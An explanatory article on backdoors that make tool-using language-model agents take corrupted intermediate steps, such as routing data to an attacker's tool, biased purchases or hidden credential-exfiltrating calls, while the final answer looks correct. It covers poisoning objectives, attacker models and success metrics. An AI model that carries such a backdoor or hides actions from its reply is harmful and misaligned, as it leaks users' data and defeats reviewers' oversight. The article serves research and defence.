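# Backdoors that corrupt an AI agent's intermediate actions while the task outcome looks correct

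## Tool-using agents, their training records and backdoors

An intermediate-step backdoor is hidden behaviour that changes how an AI agent carries out a task while the result still passes as correct. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses actions such as tool calls (requests to outside software, for instance a search engine or a shop), reads what comes back, and continues until it has finished the task. An attacker trains the hidden behaviour into the model beforehand, and it appears only under a condition the attacker chose. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea and named its purest form Thought-Attack.

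Suppose a user asks an agent to translate a letter into French, and three tools could do it well enough. The agent picks the same one every time, because the person who supplied its training examples also runs that tool. The user gets a correct translation and has nothing to complain about, but the tool's owner has gained a customer and a copy of the letter. Yang and colleagues tested this pattern with three translation tools from a public dataset. Their target was an ordinary tool standing in for a hostile one, so no eavesdropping took place, but they point out that a single call to a hostile tool would be enough.

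### The loop of thought, action and observation

The agents in that study follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Each step has three parts. The thought is written reasoning ("the user wants French, so I should call a translation tool"). The action is what the agent does, here a call to one tool with the letter as input. The observation is whatever the environment returns, here the French text. The agent reads the observation, writes another thought, and either acts again or gives its final answer.

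Yao and colleagues define a thought as having no effect on the outside world. It produces no observation and only adds text to the model's context, but it still matters because the next action usually follows from it. If the agent writes that it will use the second translator, it will very probably call it.

Yang and colleagues therefore treat a thought and its action as one unit, $ta_i$, for step $i$. With $q$ for the user's request and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the loop is

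$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i).$$

The model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on the request and everything that has happened so far, and the environment $O$ returns an observation $o_i$. The last unit, $ta_N$, contains the final answer, and a user who does not open the log sees little else. An attacker who corrupts the model cannot directly control the observations, because the environment produces them, but can change them indirectly by changing the model's calls.

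### What a trajectory records, and how models learn from it

A trajectory is the full record of one task, from the request through every step to the final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical layout for tool use. For each call, the record holds the time, the tool's name, the arguments, the result, the duration and whether the call failed. For the whole task, it holds the description, the final answer, whether the task succeeded and a reward score. In the translation case, anyone who reads the record can therefore see the name of the attacker's tool.

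Developers use trajectories to fine-tune models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2023 there was a clear reason to do this with agent records, because open models were far behind commercial ones at agent tasks. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 carry out tasks in six settings, including web shopping and operating-system commands, and fine-tuned open Llama 2 models on the records. Training adjusts the model's weights so that, given a record up to some point, the next recorded thought and action become more probable. Zeng and colleagues applied this only to the agent's part of the conversation, so the models read the tools' replies but did not have to learn to produce them.

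A model that imitates training records learns which tools to choose as well as how to use them. If every translation in the records was done with the same tool, the model learns to choose that tool.

Developers filter the records, mostly by how the task ended. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 trajectories with correct answers. Zeng and colleagues kept 1,866 trajectories, requiring a perfect final reward in every setting except one difficult web-navigation task. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench, the dataset from which the three translation tools come. It covers 16,464 programming interfaces from a public marketplace, and they kept only the solution paths that succeeded, more than 126,000 in all. A trajectory in which the agent sends the letter through the attacker's translator and ends with good French would pass all of these filters.

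Grading an agent's intermediate steps is harder than grading the outcome, because these tasks rarely have only one correct sequence of steps. If three translation tools are adequate, for example, choosing the second is not a mistake. Qin and colleagues considered it infeasible to fix a single correct path for each test instruction because there are unlimited possible paths, so they instead measured the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes successfully.

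The supply of such records has grown a lot since then. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) published 1.5 million trajectories, made by running three models against nearly 500 real tool servers. Its filter compares the agent's calls with the tools that the task specifies, and a judge model rates whether the agent took more steps than it needed. This is better than checking only the final outcome. It would catch a swapped translator if the task names the proper one, but it offers less protection when the attacker also wrote the task.

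### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned examples

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a condition chosen by the attacker, the trigger, is met. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors to 2017 work on image recognition. It divides the triggers used against language models into explicit ones, such as an inserted character or sentence, and implicit ones, such as a writing style or a syntactic structure.

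Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the definition for agents as a switch between two policies (a policy being a rule that assigns actions to observations):

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta'$ is the set of weights after the attack, $t$ is the trigger, $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious policy and $\pi^{\star}$ is the normal one. The observation $o$ includes the user's instructions. The formula describes the attacker's goal. A real model only approximates it, and may sometimes fail to respond to the trigger or misbehave when the trigger is absent.

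The attacker plants the backdoor by adding poisoned trajectories to the clean training data. In these trajectories, the trigger occurs together with the behaviour the attacker wants. A model trained on the mix learns to work normally in general and to produce the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger is present.

### Three places to put the corruption

Yang and colleagues first sort agent backdoors by whether they change the final answer. They then divide those that do by where the trigger appears, which gives three forms in total. The table shows these forms in the paper's notation, where a hat marks each element the attacker has altered.

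| Form | Trigger | Poisoned trajectory | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | in the user's request | $(\hat{q}, \dots, ta_j, \hat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \hat{ta}_N)$ | changed |
| Observation-Attack | in something the environment returns | $(q, \dots, ta_j, \hat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \hat{ta}_N)$ | changed |
| Thought-Attack | in the translation example, the topic of the request | $(q, \hat{ta}_1, \dots, \hat{ta}_{N-1}, ta_N)$ | unchanged |

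In the example given for Query-Attack, a user asks a shopping agent for sneakers, and the agent adds "Adidas" to its first search, so it never looks at other brands. The corruption can also start later in the task. An agent told to delete one file might list the directory as usual and then delete everything in it.

In an Observation-Attack, the shopping agent searches normally. If the results include Adidas sneakers, it buys a pair without considering whether another shoe would suit the user better. The attack cannot begin at the first step because the agent must first receive search results.

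The translation example is a Thought-Attack. The attacker alters the agent's intermediate steps and leaves the final answer unchanged. The notation marks every intermediate step as altered, but Yang and colleagues say this is a simplification and some may stay unchanged in practice. The request $q$ has no hat because the attacker inserts nothing into it; any translation request triggers the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues summarise the scheme as sorting attacks by trigger location, which is slightly imprecise because Thought-Attack differs from the others in leaving the answer unchanged.

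The line between changed and unchanged answers is also less sharp than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues correctly count the shopping attacks as changing the output, but a pair of Adidas sneakers in the right size and colour still satisfies a request for sneakers. A test that checks only whether the agent bought suitable shoes would pass many of these purchases, and in those cases the attacks are also intermediate-step backdoors.

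In a later variant, the agent makes the correct tool call and a second, hidden one. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that do the user's work but also send out the user's credentials. The trigger is the date in the system message (the standing text that the surrounding software places before the conversation), rather than anything in the request or a tool's reply. Other authors classify attacks by the part of the agent they target, as *BackdoorAgent* (2026) does with planning, memory and tool use.

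### Why a one-step chatbot leaves no room for Thought-Attack

A chatbot that answers a request in one step has $N = 1$ in the notation above, so it produces $ta_N$ with no steps before it. An attack can therefore have an effect only by changing the reply, which the user can read.

An agent acts before it gives its answer, and those actions have effects whether or not the answer is correct. For example, a backdoored agent translating a letter could send the letter off the user's machine before returning an accurate translation.

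Many chat models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which complicates the contrast with agents somewhat. Hu and colleagues treat this reasoning as a separate attack surface. Most of the attacks they survey corrupt it to reach a wrong conclusion, but one makes the model reason at needless length, so an attack on a chat model can also do harm before the answer, such as increasing the user's bill. But a model still needs tools to send data elsewhere or make purchases.

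### Two attackers and what they gain

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who either creates the training data or trains the agent. The two roles require different amounts of control.

The data supplier contributes trajectories to a dataset that someone else will use. In the version that Boisvert and colleagues study, this attacker controls a small fraction of the records and has no access to the model's weights or the training run. The attacker must know which tools the finished agent will have and how it must format a call, since a call that the system cannot parse never runs. Boisvert and colleagues also describe an indirect attack. Developers often collect trajectories by running a strong "teacher" agent on real websites and tools, so an attacker without direct access to the dataset can plant instructions on a page, wait for the teacher to obey them, and let the developer record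 the result.

The publisher trains the whole model and uploads its weights to a public repository, which anyone can do. Pallakonda and colleagues assume a victim who chooses a model by its benchmark scores and does not inspect the weights. They also describe a user who may review every tool call at first but, after a run of correct results, switches to automatic approval and reads only the agent's summary. The publisher controls the data, the training method and any reward, and can test the backdoor before release, but does not control the user's prompts, the environment or the monitoring afterward. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) adds that some victims will fine-tune the model further before they use it, so the backdoor also has to survive that training.

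The attacker's profit depends more on the backdoor's behaviour than on its position in the task. For example, the agent can send traffic to a favoured translator or sales to a favoured shoe brand. Access to data is probably the more serious gain. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves what it has stored about the user and sends it out in a call that looks like an ordinary search for information. The translation example also leaks data, on a smaller scale, through a call that the task required anyway.

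### When an everyday request is the trigger

In a traditional backdoor attack, the trigger is a secret, such as a rare word that nobody types by accident. The attacker has to deliver it, and Yang and colleagues argue that the harm then falls mainly on whoever deployed the model. Wang and colleagues study attackers who type the trigger directly into the agent or hide it in a web page the agent will visit.

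When a backdoor's trigger is an ordinary request, such as asking for a translation, the attacker doesn't have to send it. Users unknowingly activate the backdoor whenever they make that request, which lets the attacker exploit all of them. Input filters have no unusual string to detect because the request is genuine.

An everyday trigger makes the backdoor easier to set off in testing. A tester is unlikely to set off a backdoor that needs a secret word or a future date, but anyone who tries the agent on a few translations will set off this one. It goes unnoticed only if the tester reads the French translation without checking the list of calls.

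## How poisoned training teaches a different route to the same result

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each thought and action in a training record, given what came before it. An attacker who supplies the records can therefore change some steps of a task while keeping the final answer correct. Yang and colleagues write this goal as a formula that separates the steps the attacker changes from the final step, which the attacker leaves alone.

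### The probability of a whole route

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps $ta_1$ to $ta_N$ gives the probability that the agent takes a particular route from the request $q$, if the environment returns a particular series of observations:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}).$$

The symbol $\prod$ stands for multiplication over steps 1 to N. To translate the letter, the agent first calls a translator and then passes on the French text. Suppose it picks each of three translators with probability 1/3 and passes on the result properly with probability 0.9, whichever translator it picked. Each route then has a probability of 0.3. If training raises the probability of picking the attacker's translator to 0.98, the probability of the route through that translator rises to about 0.88, although the agent is no better or worse at the final step.

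This product has no separate factors for the observations, because changing the model's weights $\theta$ does not change how a translation service answers a given call.

### The Thought-Attack objective

For Thought-Attack, the attacker wants weights that make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,\hat{ta}_1,\dots,\hat{ta}_{N-1},ta_N)\sim \hat{D}_t}\left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid q,\hat{ta}_{<i},\hat{o}_{<i})\;\cdot\;\pi_\theta(ta_N\mid q,\hat{ta}_{<N},\hat{o}_{<N})\right].$$

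Here $\hat{D}_t$ is the set of poisoned trajectories, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over trajectories drawn from it. A hat on a thought or action means the attacker chose it. The subscript $<i$ means everything before step $i$. The bracket contains the same product of step probabilities as before, with the last step written separately.

The factors for steps 1 to $N-1$ are the probabilities of the corrupted steps. In the translation example there is only one such step, the call to the attacker's tool. The last factor is the probability of the normal, correct answer $ta_N$, which has no hat. But the history to the right of the bar has hats, so the model learns to give a correct answer after taking the attacker's route.

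Training on complete poisoned trajectories probably helps the attack work reliably. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a common weakness of agents trained on another model's records. Their own actions lead them into situations that the records never covered, and the errors compound over later turns. A complete poisoned trajectory covers the situation that follows the attacker's step, so the model has examples of how to finish the task from there.

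The attacker sets the trigger by choosing which requests go into $\hat{D}_t$, without inserting anything into the request $q$ itself. If those requests are all about translation and the clean records cover other tasks, the model learns to connect the behaviour with translation.

For this experiment, Yang and colleagues took existing ToolBench trajectories and controlled what share of the translation trajectories used the target tool. Each trajectory was a real solution to a real task, so a developer who inspected them one at a time would have found nothing false. The developer could detect the bias only by counting which tools the translation trajectories used.

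An "unchanged" final answer can also differ in wording as long as it is correct, since two translators will rarely produce exactly the same French. The experiment uses this looser sense, comparing how often the clean and backdoored agents complete their tasks.

### Why the observations change too

The observations in the formula also have hats, but the attacker does not write them. If the agent calls the attacker's translator instead of another one, the environment returns the French text from the attacker's translator.

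This affects later steps because the agent's next thought and action depend on what it has just read. Even if the shopping agent compares its search results carefully and picks the best shoe, it is choosing from a list narrowed by the corrupted first search.

An attacker who supplies training data can edit the observations in the training records, but does not control what the finished agent observes. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) inserts a trigger into a tool's recorded reply. Once the model is in use, the trigger has to reach it through a real reply.

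### Objectives that also change the answer

The formulas for Query-Attack and Observation-Attack have the same structure, but their hats fall in different places. To shorten them, let $h_i$ be the history of steps and observations before step $i$, and let $\hat{h}_i$ be that history once it includes any altered steps. The quantity inside the average is then:

| Form | Product that the attacker wants to raise | Altered steps |
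|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | $\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i\mid \hat{q},h_i)\,\prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid \hat{q},\hat{h}_i)$ | $j+1$ to $N$ |
| Observation-Attack | $\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i\mid q,h_i)\,\prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid q,\hat{h}_i)$, with $j\geq 1$ | $j+1$ to $N$ |
| Thought-Attack | $\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid q,\hat{h}_i)\cdot\pi_\theta(ta_N\mid q,\hat{h}_N)$ | 1 to $N-1$ |

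In Query-Attack and Observation-Attack, the agent behaves normally for $j$ steps, then the attacker controls every later step, including the final answer. Training therefore shifts the distribution of answers toward the one the attacker wants. If the trigger is in the request, $j$ can be zero. In Thought-Attack, the attacker's control ends one step before the final answer, so that answer stays the same as it would be without the attack.

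A backdoor can also corrupt only the model's final answer and leave its written reasoning clean, as in *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Yang and colleagues classify attacks by the trigger's location only when the attack changes the answer, so their scheme doesn't distinguish between trigger locations when the answer stays correct. Boisvert and colleagues build a poisoned trajectory from ordinary pairs of observation and action, plus one malicious pair in which the observation contains the trigger and the action sends the user's data to the attacker. The agent then continues the task and can still complete it. This attack has its trigger in an observation, like Observation-Attack, and keeps the result correct, like Thought-Attack. It's clearer to treat the trigger's location and the effect on the answer as separate properties, which an attacker can combine freely.

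### Why imitation copies the poisoned step

Training software does not usually maximise the product of probabilities directly. It works with their logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and are easier to compute with. For any single trajectory, raising one raises the other. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains agents to search for information, uses a typical version of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In slightly simplified notation, it is

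$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i \neq o}\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid c, x_{<i}).$$

Here $c$ is the task, $x_i$ is a piece of the trajectory, and $n$ is the number of pieces that are not observations. The sum skips the observations, which serve only as context. Each thought or action adds a penalty that is large when the model assigns it a low probability and close to zero when the model assigns it a high one.

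The formula does not account for whether a step was necessary, harmless or in the user's interest. Lauffer and colleagues describe each agent turn as its own training sample, with the history as the input and the recorded turn as the target. The model therefore learns to call the attacker's translator in the same way as it learns to call any other tool.

Early in training, the poisoned choice may have more influence than the steps around it, because training pushes up the score of the recorded option in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability of choosing that option. A translator that the model picks a third of the time gets a push of about 0.67, compared with 0.05 for a routine closing phrase with a probability of 0.95.

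Clean records can weaken a backdoor if they show the same kind of request with a different choice. When Yang and colleagues widened the shopping trigger from sneakers to a larger range of goods, the backdoor fired less often. They think this was mainly because some clean records contained similar keywords but ended with other brands. An attacker who supplies every translation record in a dataset avoids this conflict.

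Agents can also copy ordinary mistakes from training data that no one has poisoned. Lauffer and colleagues trained software agents on trajectories whose finished code passed every test. Some of these trajectories, which the weaker student model had written itself, contained long loops in which the agent repeatedly read the same files. Training on them reinforced the habit and made the model much worse. The researchers had to add a filter for repeated actions because passing the tests didn't guarantee that the steps were good.

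Other developers keep the successful trajectory but exclude its bad steps from the loss. *SWE-Lego* (2026) does this for responses that lead to error messages in the terminal, except when the errors are part of normal testing, and reports an improvement of more than 2 points. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) excludes thoughts and actions labelled as errors. The model can still read the bad steps and learn to recover from them without learning to produce them.

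These methods need some way to recognise a bad step. The attacker's translator returns good French and no error message, so a filter that looks for failures would leave the call in the training data. Masking could remove the poisoned step if another check had already identified it.

Further training with rewards may not remove the backdoor. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, runs the agent several times on the same task and reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. If the reward depends only on the final translation, equally good translations score the same whether the agent used the attacker's tool or another one, so the training doesn't favour the other tool. Boisvert and colleagues found that this kind of training improved their agent's success on normal tasks without removing the backdoor.

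Imitation can also teach an agent to leave the attacker's action out of its reply. Pallakonda and colleagues made their poisoned examples by inserting one extra tool call into a normal conversation. They did not change the reply that followed, so it described only the user's task. In terms of the Thought-Attack formula, the model learns to produce an ordinary $ta_N$ after a history that contains the hidden call. When the researchers showed the same call and its result to the original model, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses. The omission therefore came from the fine-tuning, even though the training never rewarded it directly.

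### The same result by another tool

A result can look correct in several ways even though the agent's intermediate steps were corrupted, and the harm depends on what the agent changed. In the translation example, the French can be as good as any other tool's, but the harm is that the letter went to a service the attacker chose. Yang and colleagues consider both an agent that does all the work with a tool it was not supposed to use and one that calls that tool just once.

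The user cannot discover this from the translation. Someone who reads the log can see which tool the agent called, but they would expect to find a translation tool in a translation task. To become suspicious, they would need to know which other tools were available and see the agent make the same choice across many requests. A company that runs the agent for many people can do this more easily than a single user. Even a consistent preference is weak evidence of an attack, since the training records may have favoured one tool by accident.

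### An acceptable but worse result

In the shopping example, the agent buys real sneakers, but another pair might have matched the request better. Yang and colleagues measured this with both the pass rate and a reward score for the purchase. With the largest number of poisoned examples in Query-Attack, the agent completed 94% of sneaker requests, while a clean model trained on the same extra requests without the poison completed 84%. But the poisoned agent's average reward was about 48, compared with 62 for the clean model.

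The researchers attribute the lower score to two causes. Choosing only from Adidas products sometimes led to a poorer match, and sometimes the agent ran out of turns because it kept browsing when no Adidas shoe had the right colour or size. The average therefore mixes worse purchases with unfinished tasks. The reward also rose and fell as the researchers added poisoned examples, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

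This kind of backdoor leaves the user with a worse product or a higher price, and competing sellers lose business. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which tests a similar bias in chatbots that recommend brands, lists biased marketing and the unfair promotion of particular companies among the risks. The user can't easily notice the bias because they see the shoes the agent bought but not the ones it ignored. A tester could compare the purchase with one made by a clean model, or check whether the agent passes over a clearly better product from another brand.

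The second test is more informative because models have brand preferences even without deliberate poisoning. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models chose familiar brands almost every time when competing products were otherwise identical, but this dominance disappeared when the products differed in quality. An agent that buys the favoured brand when everything else is equal may only be showing this ordinary bias. A backdoor would be easier to detect if the agent bought Adidas even when another shoe was better.

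### The same result with an added action

An agent can also do the user's task in the usual way and make an extra call. The harm can then be unrelated to the task. For example, a coding agent might fix a bug correctly and also send the user's passwords to an outside server. Syros and colleagues note that only the agent's permissions limit the damage, and these are often the same as the user's.

A single log can be enough to expose this attack, because a bug fix shouldn't involve uploading a password. A network administrator might also see the outgoing connection. But both depend on someone checking, and Pallakonda and colleagues expect a human reviewer to miss the extra call among many legitimate ones. A user who reads only the final summary sees no sign of the attack.

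Syros and colleagues, who study coding agents, divide payloads (the actions the attacker wants the agent to perform) by whether the original task can continue afterwards. A "truncating" payload ends the task, for example by deleting the files the agent is working on. An "interleaving" payload runs alongside the task without affecting its outcome. They test two interleaving payloads. One makes the user's machine send every later command to the attacker, and the other opens a connection through which the attacker can enter the machine.

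The training records differ in the same way. For a task-ending payload, the researchers replace the rest of the original trajectory with a short ending in which the agent performs the malicious action and stops. For a task-preserving payload, they put the malicious call beside the agent's normal calls and keep the remaining steps, so the model learns to perform the action and then finish the user's task.

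The later steps can stay the same because the added call does not interfere with them. The tests still return the same results and the bug fix is still correct. Swapping one translator for another is different because the rest of the trajectory has to follow from the new tool's French text.

Only the task-preserving version is an intermediate-step backdoor. A user whose files have disappeared will notice immediately, though too late to prevent the damage. A task-preserving payload can be just as harmful. It could delete a backup that the agent didn't need for the bug fix, and the user might not find out until they tried to restore it.

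## How attack success and stealth are measured

Measuring an intermediate-step backdoor requires checking whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's step happened along the way. Most papers report these as separate percentages. Definitions vary between papers, so an attack success rate of 80% in one may describe a different event from 80% in another.

### One hundred translation requests

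Suppose an agent with the translation backdoor receives 100 translation requests. It returns an acceptable translation for 90 of them, so its pass rate on triggered tasks is 90%. In 65 tasks it uses only the attacker's translator. In 15 it uses both the attacker's translator and another, perhaps because one of them returned an error. In the other 20 it never calls the attacker's translator.

Yang and colleagues would report two attack success rates for this agent. ASR-only counts the tasks in which the agent uses the target tool and no other translator (65%). ASR-once counts the tasks in which it calls the target tool at least once (80%). They connect ASR-once with eavesdropping and ASR-only with cases where the agent isn't supposed to use the target tool. The second pairing is a little odd, because an agent barred from a tool breaks the rule with its first call. ASR-only seems to fit lost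 business better, because competing translators get no work from the 65 tasks but still get some from the 15 in which the agent also calls them.

Both measures score each task as yes or no. An agent that sends one sentence to the attacker gets the same score as one that sends the whole letter, so a privacy study would also have to record what the calls contained.

Evaluators also need to measure the agent's pass rate separately on requests that don't trigger the backdoor. Yang and colleagues used 100 requests unrelated to translation. If this pass rate is low, users might reject the model before the backdoor can take effect.

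Neither pass rate means much without a clean model for comparison, one trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. If the clean model completes 92 of the same 100 translation requests, the two-point gap is no evidence of damage, because chance alone can produce a gap of about eight points with 100 requests per model. For the same reason, "similar" pass rates in a test this size can't rule out a small loss.

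The pass rate also ignores how good the result was, unlike the reward score in the sneaker experiment.

Papers also differ in what they count as a pass. *BackdoorAgent* uses a different test for each kind of task, such as an exact match for answers to questions and unit tests for code. Pallakonda and colleagues define "accuracy" as the share of untriggered conversations in which the model makes the tool call the user wanted, whether or not the whole task succeeds. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents under attack through prompts, memory and tool replies, and counts a task as complete if the agent used all the required tools. An agent that replaced the required translation tool with another would fail this test, but one that made every required call plus a hidden one would pass.

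Time limits can also change the score. Syros and colleagues found that their poisoned coding agents ran out of time more often, so they report results with and without those runs. On one benchmark, poisoning lowered the larger model's score by about 7 points with the timed-out runs and about 2 points without them. The 2-point drop better measures whether the agent can still solve the tasks, but the 7-point drop better measures stealth, because a user would notice the timeouts.

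### What counts as a success for the attacker

An agent can attempt the attacker's action and fail, for example by misspelling a server's address. Syros and colleagues therefore report two rates. The emit rate is the share of trials in which the model produces the malicious call, and the attack success rate also requires the call to run and have its intended effect. In one of their settings the emit rate was 41% and the attack success rate was 33%. Pallakonda and colleagues count an attack as successful once the model produces the call, so their attack success rate is closer to Syros and colleagues' emit rate.

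Attack success rates also depend on which tasks are counted. Syros and colleagues counted only trials in which the trigger reached the agent. In the Observation-Attack test, Yang and colleagues kept only the shopping requests for which a normal search returns Adidas products. Both choices are sensible for testing whether the model learned the backdoor, but the resulting rates don't measure the risk to a user. If an agent encounters the trigger in 1 task out of 50 and responds to it 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in 1.6% of the user's tasks. For an everyday trigger such as translation, that percentage depends on how often people ask for translations.

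### Why two averages do not give the joint rate

An intermediate-step backdoor needs the attacker's step and a correct result in the same task. The pass rate and the attack success rate don't show how often this happens. In the example, the agent completed 90 tasks and called the attacker's tool in 80. Everything depends on where the 10 failures fell:

| Outcome | All failures among tasks that used the attacker's tool | All failures among the other tasks |
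|---|---|---|
| Completed, attacker's tool used | 70 | 80 |
| Completed, attacker's tool not used | 20 | 10 |
| Failed, attacker's tool used | 10 | 0 |
| Failed, attacker's tool not used | 0 | 10 |

Both columns give a 90% pass rate and 80% attack success, but the joint rate is 70% in one and 80% in the other. In general, with pass rate $p$ and attack success rate $a$ measured on the same tasks,

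$$\max(0,\; p + a - 1) \;\le\; \text{joint rate} \;\le\; \min(p, a).$$

Multiplying the two averages gives 72%, which is right only if failures are equally common with and without the attack. There's no reason to expect that, since the attacker's translator could be more or less reliable than the others.

Zhang and colleagues calculate a "net resilient performance" score by multiplying a model's average pass rate without any attack by the average share of attacks that fail. GPT-4o completed 79% of tasks without an attack, and attacks on it succeeded 64% of the time on average, so its score is 28%. The score is a reasonable way to rank models, but it doesn't measure the share of tasks that GPT-4o completes safely, which could be anywhere from 15% to 36% even if its pass rate stayed at 79% under attack.

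*BackdoorAgent* rightly measures accuracy and attack success on the same triggered runs, but its main tables report the two figures separately. Under one attack on its memory, a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B showed the attacker's behaviour in 88% of runs and completed 76% of its tasks, so both must have happened in at least 64% of runs.

The same arithmetic shows a problem in the question-answering results, where the paper describes the attacker's aim as causing incorrect answers. For GPT-4o-mini, one attack that plants false documents succeeded 91% of the time, yet the agent answered 56% of the questions correctly. If both figures come from the same runs, at least 47% of the runs had both a successful attack and a correct answer. Either attack success there means something other than a wrong answer, or the two figures don't describe the same runs. A table of joint outcomes would have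 shown which explanation is right.

### False triggers

The false-trigger rate, which Pallakonda and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of untriggered tasks in which the attacker's behaviour occurs. An attacker wants it close to zero because most of an agent's tasks will normally be untriggered. At a rate of 0.5%, a company that runs 10,000 untriggered tasks a day would have about 50 unexplained calls in its daily logs.

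The rate depends heavily on which untriggered tasks the researcher picks. An agent doesn't need any translator to answer a question about films, so a rate of zero on such requests is weak evidence about a translation backdoor. A harder test would use requests close to translation, such as identifying the language of a letter or explaining a French idiom. The date trigger in *SilentCall* allows a cleaner comparison, because Pallakonda and colleagues could give the model the same requests twice and change only the year.

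An average false-trigger rate can also hide large differences between repositories. One of Syros and colleagues' models had an average rate of 5% across five code repositories, but the rate was 25% in one and zero in the other four. Someone who worked only in the affected repository would have a good chance of finding the backdoor.

If a tester runs 100 untriggered tasks and sees no malicious call, the true rate of such calls could still be as high as about 3%. The rate can also change with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Pallakonda and colleagues' models stayed below 1% at the lowest temperature but reached 2 to 4% at the highest.

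### Reveal and Bundling

Pallakonda and colleagues add two measures for backdoors that make a hidden call alongside the legitimate one. Reveal is the share of triggered responses that mention the malicious call to the user. Bundling is the share of malicious calls that the model makes together with the legitimate call.

Reveal has to be compared with a clean model's behavior, because agents omit many routine steps from their summaries. Here the baseline is the original model, which usually mentioned the call when tested.

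Pallakonda and colleagues detect a mention by searching the response for a distinctive part of the malicious command, then checking the matches by hand. This would miss a vague admission such as "I also backed up your settings", which the search wouldn't flag for review. Reveal also covers only the reply. Syros and colleagues trained their models to acknowledge the trigger and the malicious call in their written reasoning, so such a model can omit the attack from its reply while describing it in its reasoning.

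A smaller problem is that Reveal's denominator includes all triggered responses, including any in which the backdoor failed to fire and the model had nothing to reveal. This makes almost no difference in *SilentCall*, where the backdoor nearly always fires, but it would matter a lot for a weak backdoor. If the hidden call occurs in 20 of 100 triggered tasks and the model mentions it in 5 of those, Reveal is 5%, even though the model mentioned a quarter of its hidden calls.

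Bundling avoids this because it counts only the cases in which the malicious call occurred. Multiplying it by the rate of malicious calls therefore gives the joint rate. If the malicious call occurs in 80 of 100 triggered tasks and comes with the right call in 60 of those 80, Bundling is 75%, and the joint rate is 80% times 75%, or 60%.

Bundling doesn't measure whether the agent completes the task. The agent could make the legitimate call, misread the result and give the user a wrong answer, and Bundling would not change. It also doesn't measure whether a reviewer would notice the extra call. Pallakonda and colleagues treat a malicious call on its own as the easiest kind to notice, which is plausible, but Bundling doesn't test this on people.

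### Trigger persistence

For agents built on GPT models, *BackdoorAgent* reports "trigger persistence" in 44% of planning attacks, 78% of memory attacks and 60% of tool attacks. These figures match, to two decimal places, the average attack success rates that the paper gives for GPT models elsewhere, although the term suggests a measure of how long a trigger keeps influencing the agent after it first appears. The planning figure is the simple average of six attack success rates, from two models on three kinds of task, which range from 24% to 61%. The term and the figures still appear in the abstract of the paper's July 2026 conference version.

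These numbers show how often the attacks worked. An attack that changes one step counts the same as one that changes ten. To measure persistence, a researcher could run the same task with and without the trigger and count how many later steps differ beyond the normal variation between runs. *BackdoorAgent* records every step, so its logs should allow this.

### Clean agents also favour some tools

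Attack success for a tool preference can only be interpreted by comparison with a clean agent's behavior. An agent that sends half of its translation requests to one of three translators looks suspicious if a clean agent would send a third, but not if a clean agent would also send half. In the Observation-Attack test, even the clean models did what the attacker wanted in 7 to 9% of tasks.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences in seven models that nobody had poisoned to create them. They took ten groups of five interchangeable tools from the public catalogue that ToolBench uses, and for each group they prepared 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. Each model received every request five times, with the tool list rotated so that each tool came first once.

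Their measure of bias compares the model's choices with an even split. For $K$ tools, where the model chooses tool $i$ with frequency $P_i$, it is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

This is the share of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. With three translators chosen 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, this share is about 0.17.

The average bias toward particular tools ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 235B both scored about 0.33. With five tools, a model would score 0.33 if it chose one tool 53% of the time, instead of the 20% expected from an even split, and divided the rest evenly among the other four. ToolLLaMA, which Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench, scored 0.28. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but the preferences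 are large enough to be mistaken for a backdoor.

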